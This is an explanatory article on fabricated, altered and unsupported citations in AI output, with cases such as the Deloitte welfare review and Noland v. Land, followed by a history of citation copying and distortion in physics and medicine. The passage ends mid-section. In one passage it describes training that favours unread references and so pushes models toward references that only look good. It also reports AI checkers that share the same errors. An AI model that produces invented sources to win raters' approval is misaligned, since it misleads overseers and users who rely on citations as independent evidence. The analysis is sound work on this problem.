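# Fabricated sources and quotations in AI output, and how they mislead the people who check it

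## What supporting evidence is worth and how it can be false

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often cite a source for a claim. Sometimes the source does not exist, does not contain the words the model quotes from it, or deals with another subject. Such sources have appeared in court filings, government reports and scientific papers. Engineers call them hallucinations, their word for any false statements a model produces. False sources do a particular kind of harm because people use sources as corroboration, meaning evidence that should be independent of the person or system making the claim. A reader who cannot judge the claim often judges the corroboration instead, and if the same program produced both, the reader has no independent evidence.

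In July 2025 the Australian government published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises unemployed people on benefits who miss their obligations. Deloitte cited a Federal Court case, Amato v Commonwealth, on the law of welfare debts, and quoted "Justice Davis" as holding, at paragraphs 25 and 26, that the decision-maker must "be satisfied on the evidence that the debt is owed". The passage looks like ordinary legal writing. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, had told the press that the review was full of invented references. A journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors, which the department released under freedom of information law in *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025). The judge's name is Davies. The orders of 27 November 2019 do not contain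 the quotation, and they have no paragraph 25 or 26. The case number that Deloitte gave in three places belongs to an unrelated migration case. A second quotation was real but came from paragraph 9, not paragraph 30 as Deloitte had stated. These errors do not make the legal proposition false, but they leave the reader with only Deloitte's word for it.

### Four kinds of failure

A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist. Deloitte attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited them on six pages of the review. She confirmed that neither book exists, according to an earlier press query in a companion file also titled *Documents released under FOI* (2025). She had published blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law, which is probably why the invented books looked plausible.

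An *altered reference* points to a real work but gets details wrong. Deloitte cited a 2024 article by Terry Carney with the correct journal, year and volume but a title that Carney never used. More often, the reference lists the wrong authors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference that cites a real paper on testing language models' reasoning but omits two of its authors, adds a researcher who had no part in it and names the wrong conference.

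A *fabricated quotation* is a passage in quotation marks that never appeared in the named source, like the sentence attributed to Amato. An *unsupported citation* cites a real source for something it does not say. The Carney reference is an unsupported citation and also has a false title. Deloitte used it to justify a modular software design, but according to the journalist's query, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

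Where researchers draw the line between altered and fabricated references affects their counts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, counts only references with demonstrably false bibliographic information and excludes those that merely lack an author or a venue. Other researchers search by title. A program that does this would mark the Carney article as non-existent, though any welfare lawyer could work out which article Deloitte meant. Published rates of "fabricated" references therefore include some altered ones, and the proportion differs from study to study.

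Different checks catch different errors. An *existence check* is a search that establishes only whether the cited work exists. It catches fabricated references, and it also catches altered ones if the checker compares every detail with the library record. Clicking the link is not enough. Ansari describes a reference whose identifier works but leads to a real paper with different authors and a different title. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one model gave the exact title of a study on heart disease and fat tissue with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

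To catch a fabricated quotation, someone has to search the source for the quoted words. Software can do this if it has the full text. Catching an unsupported citation requires a *support check*, which means reading the source to see whether it supports the claim.

In *Noland v. Land*, a California Court of Appeal case also from 2025, a lawyer filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from earlier cases, and the court found 21 of them fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so an existence check would have passed nearly everything in the brief. But the brief quoted one real case, *Schimmel v. Levin*, at length on the rules for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), and the *Schimmel* opinion does not mention summary judgment.

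People nonetheless tend to check whether sources exist. After the press queries, the Australian department went through Deloitte's references and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required" in a table. It was careful enough to notice that Deloitte had swapped the first names of two accounting scholars and credited a parliamentary report to the wrong committee. But the table has no column for the claim each source was supposed to support. Researchers also prefer existence checks, with good reason. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose to study citations in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* because a cited work either exists or does not, so a program can check millions of references. Topaz and colleagues did not study whether sources supported the claims citing them, because judging that requires experts.

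### How much a citation should change a reader's mind

A citation raises the probability that a claim is true if true claims are more likely than false ones to have citations. This is presumably the case among careful human writers, who have to search for a source. They will find one more easily for a true claim and may drop a claim if the search fails, so a citation shows that they searched and found a source.

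Bayes' rule puts a number on this. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(citation shown, if the claim is true) ÷ P(citation shown, if the claim is false)

The prior odds are the reader's odds on the claim before seeing the citation, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The philosopher Alvin Goldman uses the same ratio in *Experts* (2001) to work out how far a layperson should trust an expert.

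The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. A reader thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The model gives a citation for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. Seeing a citation therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises them to 1.58 and the probability to only 61%. The reader then opens the source. If, among claims with a citation, sources support 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, finding that the source supports the claim multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to 86%. The table adds a third set of invented figures, for a reader who only checks whether the work exists.

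| What the reader learns | If the claim is true | If it is false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model shows a citation | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 61% |
| The cited work exists | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 66% |
| The cited work does not exist | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 39% |
| The source bears out the claim | 80% | 20% | 4 | 86% |
| The source does not bear it out | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 28% |

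Each row below the first starts from 61%. On these assumptions, an existence check that fails to find the work should lower the reader's confidence by 22 points, while one that finds it should raise confidence by only five. People who find the reference in the catalogue may feel more reassured than they should.

Everything in the first row depends on how readily the model produces citations for false claims, and the way language models work gives reason to expect a high figure. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. A reference has a rigid form (surnames, year, title, journal, pages), so a model can continue a sentence with one whether or not the work exists. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models a passage with one reference missing and asked for it. Depending on the model,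 the researchers could not find the paper named in between 10% and 98% of the answers. The models had answered without running a search, which could have found nothing. The problem may be worst where a real source would help most. The California court quotes a bankruptcy judge who thought invented cases "more likely to occur when there are little to no existing authorities available".

The Deloitte review fits this account. Deloitte said that its staff had used generative AI for "completing and formatting citations" and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department's deputy secretary repeats this in a letter of September 2025. A tool that adds footnotes to finished sentences will add them to wrong sentences as readily as to right ones. Deloitte later corrected the references and said its findings and recommendations were unchanged. That may be fair, since the reviewers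 also relied on interviews and an analysis of the department's computer code, but it suggests that the findings had not depended much on the cited sources.

### Who checks, and with what time

An *overseer* is anyone who has to evaluate a model's output, from a judge with a research staff to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. An overseer's *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that they accept as correct.

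Raters' judgments shape the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on human ratings. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Other language models now often do the rating instead. If raters of either kind favour answers with references but do not look the references up, training will push the model towards references that look good. Raters judge one answer after another, and checking whether a reference supports a claim can easily take longer than reading the answer.

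Peer reviewers and editors have more time for each document, but they spend most of it on the argument. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, assigns three to five expert reviewers to each paper, and all of Ansari's examples come from papers those reviewers had passed. A supervising researcher may know the literature well enough to notice a strange title, at least within a specialty. Clients check reports on the contract's schedule. Deloitte's client had until the close of business on 2 July 2025 to comment on the final draft of a 237-page report that was due two days later. The day before that deadline, an official sent Deloitte twelve "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers.

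Fabricated cases can get past an opponent even in court, where checking ought to be best because the opponent has every reason to find fault. In Noland, the opponent noticed nothing until the judges, who had found the fabrications themselves, raised the matter. The judges complained of the excessive time they had spent searching for cases that did not exist. Ordinary users have less incentive to check, since they often use a model to save time and looking up its sources takes up some of the time saved. In 2025, researchers began running experiments in earnest to measure how often any of these people check.

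### Two sources from one model

An answer with five references looks better supported than an answer with one, but the extra references add support only if they are independent. Courts have long applied this principle to witnesses. An accomplice who tells the same story twice has not corroborated it. Corroboration must be "extraneous to the witness who is to be corroborated", according to an English ruling quoted in *Iyer v. Hendrick Appu*, a judgment from colonial Ceylon.

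Goldman explains why using Bayes' rule. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, hearing his opinion may be some evidence, but hearing a follower repeat it adds none. However reliable the guru is, the follower would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. For two witnesses, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is the product of two factors. The first is the ratio for the first witness alone. The second is the probability that the second witness agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree if it is false. If these probabilities are equal, the second factor is 1 and the second witness adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a witness a "non-discriminating reflector". This holds even for someone who repeats the first witness only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

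A model that has given one reference for a claim will give another if asked, and there is little reason to think it does so much more readily when the claim is true. Adding more unread references, whether two or ten in total, therefore leaves the reader of the worked example at about 61%. A reader who wrongly treated ten references as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.06, would reach 72%.

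Once the reader has read them, two real works that report separate experiments can count as independent evidence, even if one model found both. If each has a likelihood ratio of 4, together they raise the reader's confidence from 61% to 96%. If the second work merely took the claim from the first, the reader should stay at 86%, the level the first work supports alone. Goldman allows for a middle case, in which the second witness hears the first one's reasons and tests them before agreeing. This agreement is some evidence, because the second witness might have refused.

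Philosophers dispute how general the principle is. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that it is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish three kinds of dependence between witnesses, who may share evidence, confer with each other, or have the same background. They also describe cases in which dependence helps. If nobody knows whether an instrument works, repeated positive readings from it suggest that it does more than generate noise, and can be worth more than one reading from each of two instruments. This exception probably does not apply to a model's references. Agreement between readings is informative because a broken instrument would give scattered results. A model asked to support a claim produces support for it, so its references will agree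 even if it has made up every one.

Asking a second model to check the first helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two sources of error in rough numerical estimates. One model's repeated answers to a question vary almost independently around that model's average, so averaging them removes the variation. But the averages are also wrong, and different models tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

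Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, turn this into a count of witnesses. They asked models to pick the better of two answers and measured how strongly the models' errors went together. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the number of independent judges carrying the same statistical information is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and so were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These models were comparing answers, not checking citations. The formula doesn't predict how often a majority vote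 will be right, but it shows that a unanimous vote may add little to a single one.

The lawyer in Noland had tried this remedy. He wrote a draft, had ChatGPT "enhance" it, and ran the result through other AI systems to look for errors. Mixon, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, identifies these systems as Claude, Gemini and Grok, and thinks they amplified one another's fabrications. The court's opinion shows only that the false quotations remained after these checks. The lawyer had not read the enhanced briefs before filing them, nor had he read the cases they cited, which were the only evidence independent of all four programs.

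## 1983 to 2005: Repeated misprints show that references are copied

Long before language models existed, people cited works they had not read. A scholar often finds a work in another paper's reference list and can copy the entry without opening the work. A copy of a correct entry looks the same as a reference taken from the title page, but a copy of an entry with a mistake will probably repeat the mistake. From 1983 onwards, a few librarians used these repeated mistakes to find out how much scholars copy, and two engineers later did the same using the mathematics of statistical physics.

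The more they copy, the fewer independent judgments stand behind a long list of citing papers.

### A wrong title and a wrong quotation

In *Sociobiology*, the biologist Edward O. Wilson cited a pair of articles by W. D. Hamilton and got their title wrong. In *An investigation of the validity of bibliographic citations*, Broadus (1983) found 148 later papers that cite both the book and the articles. Of these, 34 (23%) give the same wrong title.

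Broadus set out to test the charge that writers lift references without consulting the originals, but he did not think that his 23% proved it. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, quote his reasons. A writer may note down the reference while reading Wilson, then look up Hamilton's article without noticing that the title in the notes is slightly wrong. Another writer may copy the reference without looking at the article, and a research assistant may then correct the title while checking the footnotes. Broadus concluded only that one writer may have lifted the reference and that there was some doubt about another.

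His 23% could also underestimate copying, because it would not include a writer who copied the entry from a third paper that had the title right.

Hoerman and Nowicke had stronger evidence from a case that involved a whole passage and not just a title. In his 1969 dissertation, the sociologist Jonathan Cole quoted the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset on what mediocre scientists contribute to science. Cole's version differs from the English translation of Ortega's book in three places. It has "civilization" instead of "civilisation" and "of its wheel" instead of "in its wheel", and it omits five sentences without marking the gap. Hoerman and Nowicke collected more than thirty articles that discuss the idea. Seven of them reproduce the quotation and list Ortega's book as a source, and six of those seven have all three errors. An American author might change the spelling, and anyone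 can mistake a preposition, but it is hard to believe that several people independently dropped the same five sentences.

Later errors show who took the passage from whom. In 1972 Cole and his brother Stephen gave the wrong page numbers for it, apparently because someone had looked it up in a different edition, and five other articles repeat those numbers. In 1986 another author, Snizek, turned the book's title, *The Revolt of the Masses*, into *The Revolution of the Masses*. Two Dutch researchers, Nederhof and Van Raan, then used the false title in two papers. The later of these papers cites Ortega but neither the Coles nor Snizek, so a reader would assume that its authors had gone to the book. (What Ortega had meant suffered on the way too.)

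The same collection of articles shows that someone who repeats an error may still have read the source. Eugene Garfield, who founded the citation index on which much of this research relies, had almost certainly looked at Ortega's book, because he gave the right pages and used the title of the chapter, which nobody else in the collection mentions. Yet in a later article he repeated the Coles' wrong page numbers, so he must have taken the details from somebody else's list on that occasion.

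Hoerman and Nowicke thought the practice was common, perhaps normal, but said they could not prove it. They also pointed out that scholars presumably copy correct references as often as incorrect ones. To estimate how common copying was, someone had to work out how many undetected correct copies there were for each incorrect one.

### The first estimate

M. V. Simkin and V. P. Roychowdhury, of the University of California, Los Angeles, did this in 2002. Misprints are rare, so they needed papers with many citations. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had 4,301 citations in the database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI). They compared the volume, page number and year in each citation with the correct ones, and counted two misprints as identical only if every digit matched.

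In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury found 196 citations with a misprint but only 45 distinct misprints. The most common, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times. They point out that there are 10,000 possible four-digit page numbers, so two people who make independent mistakes should almost never write the same wrong one.

Call the total number of misprints T and the number of distinct ones D. At least T − D = 151 of the citers repeated a misprint that somebody else had already made, and these people presumably copied. Nothing shows that the other 45 copied, so Simkin and Roychowdhury gave them the benefit of the doubt. The share of citers who took the details from the original, R, is then

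R = D ÷ T = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 23%

The benefit of the doubt is too generous, because people can make a new misprint while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury reach the same figure without it in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, a popular article from 2006. On average, each distinct misprint was copied 151 ÷ 45, or about 3.4, times, including copies of copies. A copier who doesn't know that an entry is wrong will treat it like any other, so correct entries should also have about 3.4 copies each. For every citation taken from the original, about 3.4 are therefore copied from it, directly or indirectly, and the share taken from the original is 1 ÷ (1 + 3.4), or about 23%.

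### A model of how misprints spread

A fuller model, in Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, which appeared in 2005, follows a reference from paper to paper:

1. A new citer comes across the work in a paper that already cites it, chosen at random.
2. With probability R, the citer takes the details from the original.
3. Otherwise, with probability 1 − R, the citer copies the entry from the paper where they found it, along with any misprint it contains.
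4. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M.

The model predicts what share of all references will be wrong in the long run. Let s be the share that is wrong at present. There are two ways for the next reference to be wrong. The citer may make a new misprint, with probability M. Or the citer may make no new misprint (probability 1 − M) but copy (1 − R) from an entry that was already wrong (s). The chance that the next reference is wrong is therefore

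M + (1 − M) × (1 − R) × s

At the start almost every entry is correct, so new references are wrong more often than existing ones and s rises. It levels off once new references are wrong exactly as often as existing ones, which is when this expression equals s. Solving for s gives

s = M ÷ (R + M − RM)

Suppose citers make a new misprint 1% of the time (M) and consult the original 20% of the time (R). Then the share of citations with a misprint is s = 0.01 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01 − 0.002), or about 4.8%. Copying has made misprints nearly five times as common as they would be if everyone consulted the original, when the share would be 1%. The share would be 2% if half consulted the original, and 9.2% if only a tenth did. As long as M is much smaller than R, copying multiplies the misprint rate by roughly 1 ÷ R.

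The Kosterlitz and Thouless paper is close to the worked example. Its 45 distinct misprints among N = 4,301 citations put M at about 1%, and 4.6% of its citations are wrong. Putting D ÷ N for M and T ÷ N for s, and solving for R, gives

R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D) ≈ 22%

This assumes that s has already levelled off, which takes a very long time. The earliest citers have few wrong entries to copy, and the errors accumulate slowly after that. Simkin and Roychowdhury worked out the expected share after N citations:

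s = (M ÷ x) × (1 − 1 ÷ N^x), where x = R + M − RM

With M at 1% and R at 20%, the expected share after 4,301 citations is only 4.0%. The real share is higher, so people must have copied somewhat more than the simpler formula implies, and the estimate of R falls to 17%. The correction also prevents a wrong conclusion about famous papers. When R is small, the ratio of total to distinct misprints keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of citations, so anyone who compared papers by D ÷ T alone could conclude that scientists are less likely to read the most famous ones, even if they treat all papers alike.

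### Twelve papers together

These formulas give averages, but a single case can be far from the average, since a misprint in an early and popular paper may spread much further than one that appears late. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore simulated the model. For each of twelve papers, they ran it a million times, trying values of R from 0 to 0.9, and counted how often each value produced exactly the number of misprints they had found. They used Bayes' rule to turn those counts into a probability for each value of R. The table shows five of the twelve papers, including those with the lowest and highest estimates.

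| Cited paper | Citations | Misprints | Distinct misprints | R from D ÷ T | R from simulation (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (1974) | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 12% | 10% |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless (1973) | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 23% | 15% |
| Bak and Tang (1989) | 397 | 61 | 18 | 30% | 19% |
| Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) | 1,717 | 33 | 14 | 42% | 31% |
| Feigenbaum (1978) | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 58% | 49% |

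(The Wilson in the table is the physicist K. G. Wilson, not the author of *Sociobiology*.)

If R is the same for all twelve papers, the pooled data give it a median of 18% and a 95% probability of being below 34%. To test whether a single R could produce estimates as far apart as 10% and 49%, Simkin and Roychowdhury set R to 20% for every paper and looked at where each real total fell among the simulated ones. The twelve totals were spread about as evenly as expected by chance, so chance alone could explain the differences between the estimates. But a test on twelve papers would probably miss moderate differences in R, and there is no strong reason to think that physicists treated all twelve alike.

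Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that scientists copy about 70 to 90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. The range is loose, because an R of 34%, at the edge of their own limits, would mean that scientists copy 66%.

### Does copying mean not reading?

In the 2002 article, Simkin and Roychowdhury reported that only about 20% of citers read the original. This started a lively public debate, mostly about whether someone who copies a reference has necessarily failed to read the work. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave two reasons to think that people who copy references usually haven't read the work. Before the internet, copying an entry took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so a person who had the original had little reason to copy. And a person who used a misprinted entry to find the original would probably have noticed the misprint.

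The second argument works well for page numbers, since a wrong one sends the reader to the wrong place in the volume. But it doesn't cover people who got the paper another way, such as from a colleague, read it, and months later copied the details from whatever reference list was handy. Garfield seems to have done something like this with Ortega. By 2005 Simkin and Roychowdhury accepted that not reading "can not be rigorously proved". They appealed to Occam's razor instead and kept calling copiers "non-readers" for convenience.

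Their definition of a reader can also include people who never read the paper, because it counts anyone who got the reference's details from a trusted source, meaning the original or a well-kept database. R therefore measures where the details of a reference came from, and the share of citers who had read the paper could be higher or lower.

### Other explanations for identical misprints

Some identical misprints come from the same author, because people reuse their own reference lists. To see how much this mattered, Simkin and Roychowdhury checked all 196 misprinted citations of the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper. When they counted repetitions among papers with a shared author as a single misprint, the total fell from 196 to 157, and the first estimate rose from 23% to 29% (45 ÷ 157). When they instead counted authors who repeated their own misprint as readers, the 11 such repetitions brought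 the estimate to 56 ÷ 196, again 29%. They did not adjust the full model for shared authors.

Critics also objected, correctly, that some misprints are likelier than others, so two people might make the same one by chance. About two thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips, such as a wrong, missing or extra digit, or two digits swapped. More than fifty such slips are possible in a typical reference. A slip with a probability of one in fifty should have appeared about four times among the 196 misprints, but the most common misprint appeared 78 times. Its probability would have to be about 40% for chance to explain that. This reply rules out coincidence as an explanation for the large clusters of identical misprints. It is weaker for misprints that appear only two or three times, and Simkin and Roychowdhury agreed that someone should measure how likely the various slips are.

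In a few misprinted citations, the author, journal, volume and year are all correct but the page number is completely different. Simkin and Roychowdhury think that the citer was copying from a list and probably took the page number from the neighbouring entry.

The ISI database was another possible source of error. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of its misprinted citations in the citing articles. In 16 of them, or 18%, the article had the correct volume, page and year, so the database had introduced the error. They called this "noise with which we can live". It could matter more than that, because a database that wrongly "corrects" a reference may do so in the same way each time, and those errors would look just like copying. If 18% of the Kosterlitz and Thouless misprints were the database's own and all of them were repeats, the first estimate would rise from 23% to 28%, or to about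 35% with the stricter correction for shared authors. Even in this case, which is close to the worst, citers would have copied about 65% of the references. But the database also corrects some genuine misprints without leaving a record, and nobody can say how many.

### From famous papers to ordinary ones

All twelve papers are by well-known physicists, and ten had more than 800 citations each. Physicists may well cite such famous papers out of habit, or to show which tradition they belong to, without needing anything in them.

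The model implies that people copy references to less famous papers less often. R is the probability that a citer who finds a paper in someone else's list goes on to consult the original. Other citers find the original directly, which the model says happens with probability 1 ÷ n when the paper has n citations so far. This has almost no effect on the results for a paper with thousands of citations, but a large effect for one with few. With R at 20%, about four of the first ten people to cite a paper will have consulted it. Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the model, with the same R, to the citation counts of papers in *Physical Review D*, a physics journal. They calculated that on average about 33% of citations came from someone who had consulted the original. Citers would then have copied about 67%, slightly below the 70 to 90% that the same article gives for science in general.

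In earlier work on the same journal, Simkin and Roychowdhury had mistakenly counted misprinted references as papers, which allows a rough check. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) explains that 5,735 of the more than 24,000 "papers" in their data were misprinted references listed as separate works. These had 17,382 citations, or about 5% of the total. If D is 5,735 and T is 17,382, the first estimate of R is D ÷ T, which is also 33%. The exact agreement is partly luck, because D ÷ T is a crude measure. Still, the data cover twenty years of a whole journal rather than a dozen famous papers, and they also suggest that citers copied most of their references.

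All of this evidence is from physics. Simkin and Roychowdhury compare their result with two cases from other fields, but both are too small to show that it holds outside physics. Hoerman and Nowicke's six out of seven, or 86%, agrees with the physics result. Broadus's 23% seems not to, but Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect that many of the authors he studied had copied from a third source rather than from Wilson's book.

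### Where references come from now

Simkin and Roychowdhury collected their data in late 2002 and early 2003, and many of the citations date from a time when authors had to type out every entry by hand. Authors now mostly download them. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, mainly in computer science, for their main source of the title, year and venue when they add a citation. Of the 84 who answered, 61 (72.6%) use the "Cite" button in Google Scholar, an academic search engine, to get a finished entry to paste in. Another 15 (17.9%) export the entry from the publisher's site. Only four (4.8%) copy it from other papers, and the true number may be lower, since the full table of answers also lists those four under publishers' sites. The survey is small and relies on people's reports of their own habits, but the gap between downloading and copying is too wide to be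 explained by those limits.

By the 2002 definition, nearly everyone who uses the button or a publisher's site is a "reader", because they took the details from a trusted source. R would be around 90%. At that level copying hardly multiplies errors, and with M at 1%, the long-run share of wrong entries is 1.1%. Yet pressing a button takes less contact with the work than copying an entry by hand. In the same survey, 39 of 94 respondents (41.5%) admitted to pasting in an entry from the internet without checking it. We could now infer very little from a high R about how many citers had opened the paper.

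Downloading also makes identical errors weaker evidence that authors copied references from each other's papers. Xu and colleagues found a machine-learning paper, known as AugMix, cited under the same wrong title in 16 conference papers, which would once have been strong evidence of such copying. The cite button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, was giving out the wrong title, so all 16 groups of authors could have got it there independently.

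The estimate of 18% therefore describes how physicists cited famous papers up to about 2003, and nobody can simply repeat the method on recent papers to update it. But authors still copy references from other papers. Xu and colleagues traced one error from a paper at a leading conference into later papers whose authors had copied the entry. Such copying still matters for references to works that do not exist, because a citer has no original to consult.

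## From 2009: How claims change as they are cited

People can describe a work correctly or wrongly whether they read it or only copied the reference. Misprints can't show whether the description is right, because they concern only titles, volumes and page numbers. To find out, a researcher has to read the citing papers alongside the papers they cite. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) does this for a single medical belief. The papers it studies cite real publications, yet the belief came to look much better supported than the experiments justified.

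### A belief about a muscle disease

Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many specialists have believed that it also plays a part in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that patients' muscle fibres produce it. Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, collected every English-language paper on this belief listed by October 2007 in PubMed, an index of medical research. He copied out each statement of the belief, noted which papers it cited, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He found 242 papers and 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical.

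He also counted citation paths, which are chains of papers where each cites the next. He found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. Paths multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create 40 paths to those experiments, although nobody has done a new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold.

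One of the three kinds of distortion Greenberg describes is *citation bias*, the neglect of conflicting results. Ten of the most important papers contained original data on the belief. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

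One of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. It reported that immune cells invading the muscle produce beta amyloid in every inflammatory muscle disease. If so, the protein may not come from the muscle fibres and is not specific to this disease. The paper's authors never cited these data again, although they cited other experimental papers about beta amyloid 104 times.

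This can happen without any intent to deceive. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on how researchers fool themselves, the lecturer recalls regularly citing three twin studies that showed a strong genetic influence on children's language disorders. For a year or two she left out a fourth study with very different results, though she knew it well and had worked with its authors. She noticed the omission only when writing a review.

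*Amplification* occurs when a claim gains support through citations to papers that contain no data on it. In Greenberg's network, 63% of citation paths ran through one review article, compared with about 2% for a paper picked at random, and 95% of paths ran through four reviews by one research group. A reader who traced the references back from a recent paper would probably pass through one of these reviews and end up at the same few experiments.

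Greenberg uses the term *invention* for facts created through citation. One paper suggested that certain deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage to the fibres, and cited the earlier paper as proof. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim and supported it with 37 citations, nine of which led to papers with no statement about which change came first. In another case, a laboratory found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this result as confirming the belief. Ten years later, those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

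Greenberg also found these distortions in grant proposals. He requested 27 from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, all funded. Eight contained citation bias or invention, and one used the supposed early appearance of the protein to justify the planned research.

Greenberg thinks the belief may be an *information cascade*, in which people accept the prevailing view over their own evidence. Many authors may not have known about the critical results, since the reviews did not report them. They could see that many papers agreed, but they could not have told from a reference list that the agreement went back to one laboratory.

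To test how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg ran a simulation in which every supportive statement also cited the critical findings available at the time. He then ranked the papers with the kind of algorithm that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. Five of the six critical papers now ranked as authorities, whereas none had before. This was partly to be expected, because adding citations to a paper tends to raise its rank, but it does show that the critical papers lacked citations rather than relevance. Greenberg did not test whether the belief is true. He chose it for its importance to patients, so we can't infer from his study how many other medical beliefs have a similar history.

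### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had reviewed the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, one of them major. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients with no such history. The letter does not give the doses, the length of treatment or the number of patients without a history of addiction, so readers can't calculate the rate of addiction among those patients.

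Doctors later cited the letter in support of prescribing opioids for chronic pain, which patients take at home for months or years. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), an analysis in the same journal, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters from the same weeks had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently assessed how each citing article presented the letter. They found that 439 articles (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Some of the 491 may have cited the letter for another purpose or to criticise it, but at least 322 articles must be in both groups. More than half of all the citing articles therefore used the letter as evidence of low risk without mentioning that its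 patients were in hospital.

Some authors went further. CBS News quotes one citation claiming that pain patients with no history of abuse are "literally at no risk for addiction". Most of the distortion was subtler. Porter and Jick had written that addiction was rare, but those who cited them omitted the hospital setting. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, call this over-generalisation, one of their nine categories of incorrect citations of real sources. *The opioid epidemic*, a review article that holds the letter partly responsible for changing doctors' attitudes, mentions the hospital but says the four patients became addicted "after leaving the hospital". The letter contains no information about patients after they left.

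Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America by easing doctors' fears of addiction. Citations rose considerably after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, a study of industry documents, lists the letter among 15 articles that the industry used to support claims about safety and effectiveness. Citation counts can't separate the effect of the medical literature from that of the marketing. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

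### How often citations misstate their sources

Greenberg's network and the 1980 letter are notorious cases. To measure the ordinary rate of error, researchers sample references from medical journals and compare the sources with what the citing authors wrote. In these studies, a "quotation" is any statement that an author attributes to a source, usually in the author's own words. A serious "quotation error" is therefore an unsupported citation, not a fabricated quotation.

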